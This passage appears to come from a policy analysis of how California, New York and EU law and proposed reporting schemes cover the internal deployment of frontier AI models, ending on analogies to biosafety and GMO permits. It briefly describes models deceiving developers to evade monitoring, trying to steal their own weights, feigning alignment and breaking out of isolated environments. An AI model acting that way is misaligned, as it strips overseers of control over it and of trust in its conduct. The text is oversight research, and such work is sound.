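Under both states' laws, an event that happens entirely inside a company can count as a critical safety incident. One example is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

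The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may also consider additional reporting requirements. It could ask for more than a summary, or perhaps give companies a common reporting format.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI models and AI systems separately. A model becomes part of a system when a developer adds other components, such as a user interface. In the Act's definitions, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, "placing on the market" means first making a system or a general-purpose model available in the EU. "Putting into service" applies only to systems and includes supplying one "for own use".

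A developer's duties for a general-purpose model begin when it places the model on the market. If an American developer gives its staff in Paris a new coding agent, it has arguably put a system into service, but it has less clearly placed the underlying model on the market.

Under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, a model should count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise limits the exception to models without systemic risk. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations are powerful enough to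 pose systemic risk. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so the strongest internal models would almost certainly exceed it.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) concludes that the Act arguably covers internal deployment but that the question remains open. There are two relevant exemptions:

- **Scientific research:** the Act does not apply to a model or system that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Apollo reads this narrowly, because the EU distinguishes scientific research from work aimed at a product. A model that helps to build the next commercial model would probably not qualify.
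- **Work before deployment:** the Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Apollo notes that nobody has settled exactly which activities this includes.

It is unclear whether the second exemption covers Model C, the half-trained checkpoint. Its training is still under way, which suggests that it is exempt. But engineers have given it tools and rely on it to change training code, so they may also have put a system into service. The Act may not apply at all if Model C's users and all its output stay in California.

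The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* still treats systems and models differently. The European Commission's guidance counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the EU. But the Commission's *General FAQ* notes that this guidance is not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

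A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the 10^25 threshold, which may happen before training ends. The Commission learns from this notice that the model exists, but not how staff will use it. The Act does not settle whether developers should have separate tiers for internal use.

### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which is more specific than the Act about the period before release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that the Code requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, and to run evaluations when computing power or the model's affordances change in certain ways. Signatories must also update their reports on a model if its capabilities change materially,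 for instance because it gets new tools. These rules resemble usage thresholds, since new access can prompt a new assessment without further training.

The Code covers much of what a company would need to know about internal use. Delaney and colleagues note that signatories must consider whether a model can automate AI research and must protect against insiders, including models that try to steal their own weights. Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

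The Code lets signatories define their own risk tiers and decide what level of risk is acceptable, so they can use either separate internal-use tiers or extended safety levels. Kwon and Casper worry that a company could use this freedom to classify its own offices as a low-risk setting with weaker safeguards.

It is less certain that the AI Office would receive a detailed report on an internal model. Kwon and Casper say that these reports are due only when a developer places a model on the market, so for a purely internal model the office would mainly see the company's general framework. But they also argue that building a model into an internal system usually counts as placing it on the market. If that is right, the detailed report should be due as well.

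### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper compared the laws of California, New York and the EU with a proposed American federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps that could leave internal models without oversight.

California and New York do not define "extensive" internal use. It could depend on how long staff use a model, how many use it or how heavily they rely on it. The federal bill would require developers to hand over code and model weights on request, but it would prohibit companies that do not comply only from deploying models externally. A company could use a model internally for years without triggering that prohibition.

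Assessments at fixed times can miss changes to internal models, which can change from day to day because no customers depend on a stable version. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains, connects to new tools and gives new tasks throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, even though each change seemed too small to report. A whole period of internal use can also fall between two quarterly summaries, as could the six weeks in which Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before its announcement.

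Regulators usually learn about an internal model only from its developer, whereas a released model has users, critics and competitors who may notice problems. New York's registration requirement identifies companies but not the models they use, and both New York and California ask for summaries rather than the underlying test results. California protects some employees who report dangers, though legislators dropped contractors from this protection. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's act.

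Their suggested remedies do not clearly favour one design. They argue that internal deployment should trigger the same safety and security requirements as external deployment of a comparable system, which is close to the extended-level approach. But to settle the scope of a law, they suggest what amount to usage thresholds: whether a company relies on a system's work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards.

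Another option is to apply the rules once a company has used a set total amount of computing power to run an internal model. A regulator could check this more easily than reliance on the model, and it would be harder to evade. But it would be a cruder guide to danger, since a model could do serious damage with little computing power by making one short change to a training program.

### What an internal risk report should contain

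Delaney and colleagues propose a single form of report that would satisfy all three jurisdictions. A developer would ask three questions about an internal system:

1. Does it pose a higher risk than any system the developer has released? It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have been through a kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out.
2. Has anything invalidated the existing safety case, or is there no safety case yet? If so, the developer should send the regulator a new or updated one within 14 days.
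3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, the developer should send a routine one, even if little has changed.

The quarterly report is meant to catch small changes that add up. The 14-day limit is about half the 30 days Anthropic allows itself for its analyses, but neither limit prevents staff from using the model in the meantime.

Each report would cover harm that a model causes on its own initiative and harm that an insider causes with it. For both, the developer would discuss means, motive and opportunity:

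| | A misbehaving model | A malicious insider |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Tests of research and software skills, and of covert reasoning | How much the model helps compared with public ones |
| Motive | Behaviour in tests where it seems to be unobserved, and past misbehaviour | Staff vetting and records of security violations |
| Opportunity | Its permissions, and how well monitoring works | The number of people with each kind of access, and logs of their use |

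Arguments that a model lacks the means for sabotage will weaken as models improve. Delaney and colleagues think arguments about opportunity are strongest when testers regularly try to defeat the controls. They expect motive to matter most in the long run, because a very capable model with wide access may have both the means and the opportunity. Motive is also the hardest of the three to measure, since models sometimes pretend to be aligned.

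Regulators would receive the material on insiders in a confidential annex, because details of staff vetting and monitoring would help an employee evade them. Companies would also have to present the best arguments against their own conclusions and explain any missing evidence, so that readers could tell whether a company had considered a test unnecessary or forgotten it.

The proposal is weakest on changes in access. Delaney and colleagues say that a minor change, such as adding one tool, does not by itself bring a system into scope. This is sensible for most tools, but one tool could let a model change the code that trains its successor. Their definition of internal use includes released models with expanded access, so a developer should read the exception as covering only tools that add little risk.

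A separate internal tier would make these reports easier to write. Most of the evidence about opportunity concerns permissions, monitoring and access, which a company with usage thresholds and an internal-use board already has to record. A company with extended levels would have good evidence about means from its capability tests, but it might have to collect the rest for the report.

Reports based on extended levels would make capabilities slightly easier to compare within a company, because a regulator could check an internal model's level against those of the company's released models. Neither design helps much with comparisons between companies, because Google's research levels and OpenAI's High threshold describe different abilities, and two internal boards could use the word "monitoring" for very different systems. Delaney and colleagues recommend common templates, which would help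 more than either design. Every company could use a template to report how many agents can change training code without review, whatever its thresholds.

### Permits for microbes, chemicals and pesticides

Stix and colleagues looked for precedents in other industries whose products can cause harm before they are sold. They considered nuclear reactors, experimental aircraft, drugs and medical devices, but gave most attention to biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides. They judged the last three closest to AI in how fast, widely and irreversibly harm could spread.

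In the United States, a laboratory that works with dangerous **biological agents** must register with the federal government before it holds any of several dozen listed microbes and toxins, such as the Ebola virus. The registration covers particular agents, people, places and activities, and the government screens everyone who will have access. The laboratory must amend its registration before it starts a different kind of work with a microbe it already holds. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be asking an outside body for permission before putting an existing model to a new and more dangerous use.

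A company that wants to make a new chemical in the United States normally has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days beforehand. It can apply for an exemption for test marketing, which means supplying a limited amount to a limited number of customers for a set time. The EPA can grant the exemption if it finds no unreasonable risk, and can attach conditions. Because test marketing involves customers, it is more like giving a model to a few trusted partners than like internal use. A separate exemption, for small quantities that a company uses only for research under the supervision of a qualified person, is closer to internal use.

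**Pesticide** developers need field data before they can register a product. They generally don't need a permit for laboratory work or for trials on up to 10 acres of land. For larger trials they must get an experimental use permit from the EPA, which limits where and how they may use the pesticide. For some genetically modified microbes, the EPA requires notice even before small outdoor trials. Ten acres is a reasonable limit for a chemical that stays roughly where it is sprayed, but a microbe can multiply and spread. The same reasoning counts against exempting an AI model from internal rules just because few people use it.

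### Contained use and deliberate release in the EU

EU law on genetically modified organisms is the clearest example of separate tiers. Directive 2009/41/EC covers the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, meaning work behind barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment. Directive 2001/18/EC covers the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms.

Under the contained-use directive, a laboratory assigns each use to one of four risk classes. It must notify the authorities before it first uses its premises for such work, and it needs their consent before starting work in the two highest classes. The class depends on the use as well as the organism, so a laboratory may have to reclassify its work when it changes an experiment, even if the microbe stays the same.

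A low class inside the laboratory does not permit anyone to release the organism. The deliberate-release directive requires a fresh assessment and consent, with different procedures for field trials and for sale. There are therefore three stages, which correspond roughly to the ones OpenAI uses:

| Stage in the EU directives | Closest AI stage | Main similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Contained use | Research in an isolated environment | Barriers limit what can escape |
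| Field trial | Internal deployment | The developer is still learning, but the barriers are weaker |
| Placing on the market | External deployment | Many people outside the developer are exposed |

Using a model inside a company resembles a field trial in terms of containment, because a model that employees use for ordinary work is no longer isolated as it would be in a laboratory.

### Biosafety levels

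Biosafety levels, on which Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels, are sets of precautions for laboratories. They run from 1, for microbes not known to make healthy adults ill, to 4, for dangerous and often untreatable ones such as Ebola. Each level combines working practices, safety equipment and building design. At level 4, staff either handle microbes inside sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply.

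Biosafety levels govern work inside the laboratory. They contain no rules for selling microbes to the public, because laboratories that handle pathogens such as Ebola don't plan to release them. Anthropic's early levels borrowed this scale for internal work and also used it to set conditions for releasing models.

Biosafety levels depend on the procedure as well as the microbe. American guidance allows laboratories to handle routine blood samples that may contain HIV at level 2, but recommends level 3 for growing the virus in large volumes. Anthropic modeled its AI safety levels on biosafety levels but based them on capabilities alone, so biosafety levels are closer to a usage threshold.

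### Where the analogy breaks down

All these precedents support writing specific rules for work before release, but they rely on two things that a company's own framework lacks.

One difference is that other hazardous industries answer to an outside authority. A laboratory that wants to work with a listed microbe cannot approve its own registration, whereas an AI company can write its internal thresholds, decide whether a model has reached them and change them later. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit trial protocols before testing on people. New York's new requirement falls well short of this. A large developer needs a current disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in the state, but the statement mostly covers the company's ownership, addresses and contacts, and the company doesn't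 have to wait for anyone to judge its models safe.

This difference weakens the case for copying only the internal tier. Much of the value of the EU's contained-use rules comes from having an authority that can refuse consent. An internal-use board of the company's own executives would have the same place in the process but much less independence.

The other is a physical boundary. Laboratories keep microbes in sealed cabinets, and although accidents happen, the microbes cannot look for faults in the lock. OpenAI's models have broken out of isolated environments. AI companies already rely on models to help maintain containment, using them for security work and for monitoring other models.

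Biological regulators can also start from a list of known dangers. Scientists already know what the Ebola virus does, and a laboratory's registered sample will change little over several months. An AI developer has to test a new model to discover its abilities, and further training can change them within weeks. A permit for a named model would therefore need an expiry date or a limit on further training.
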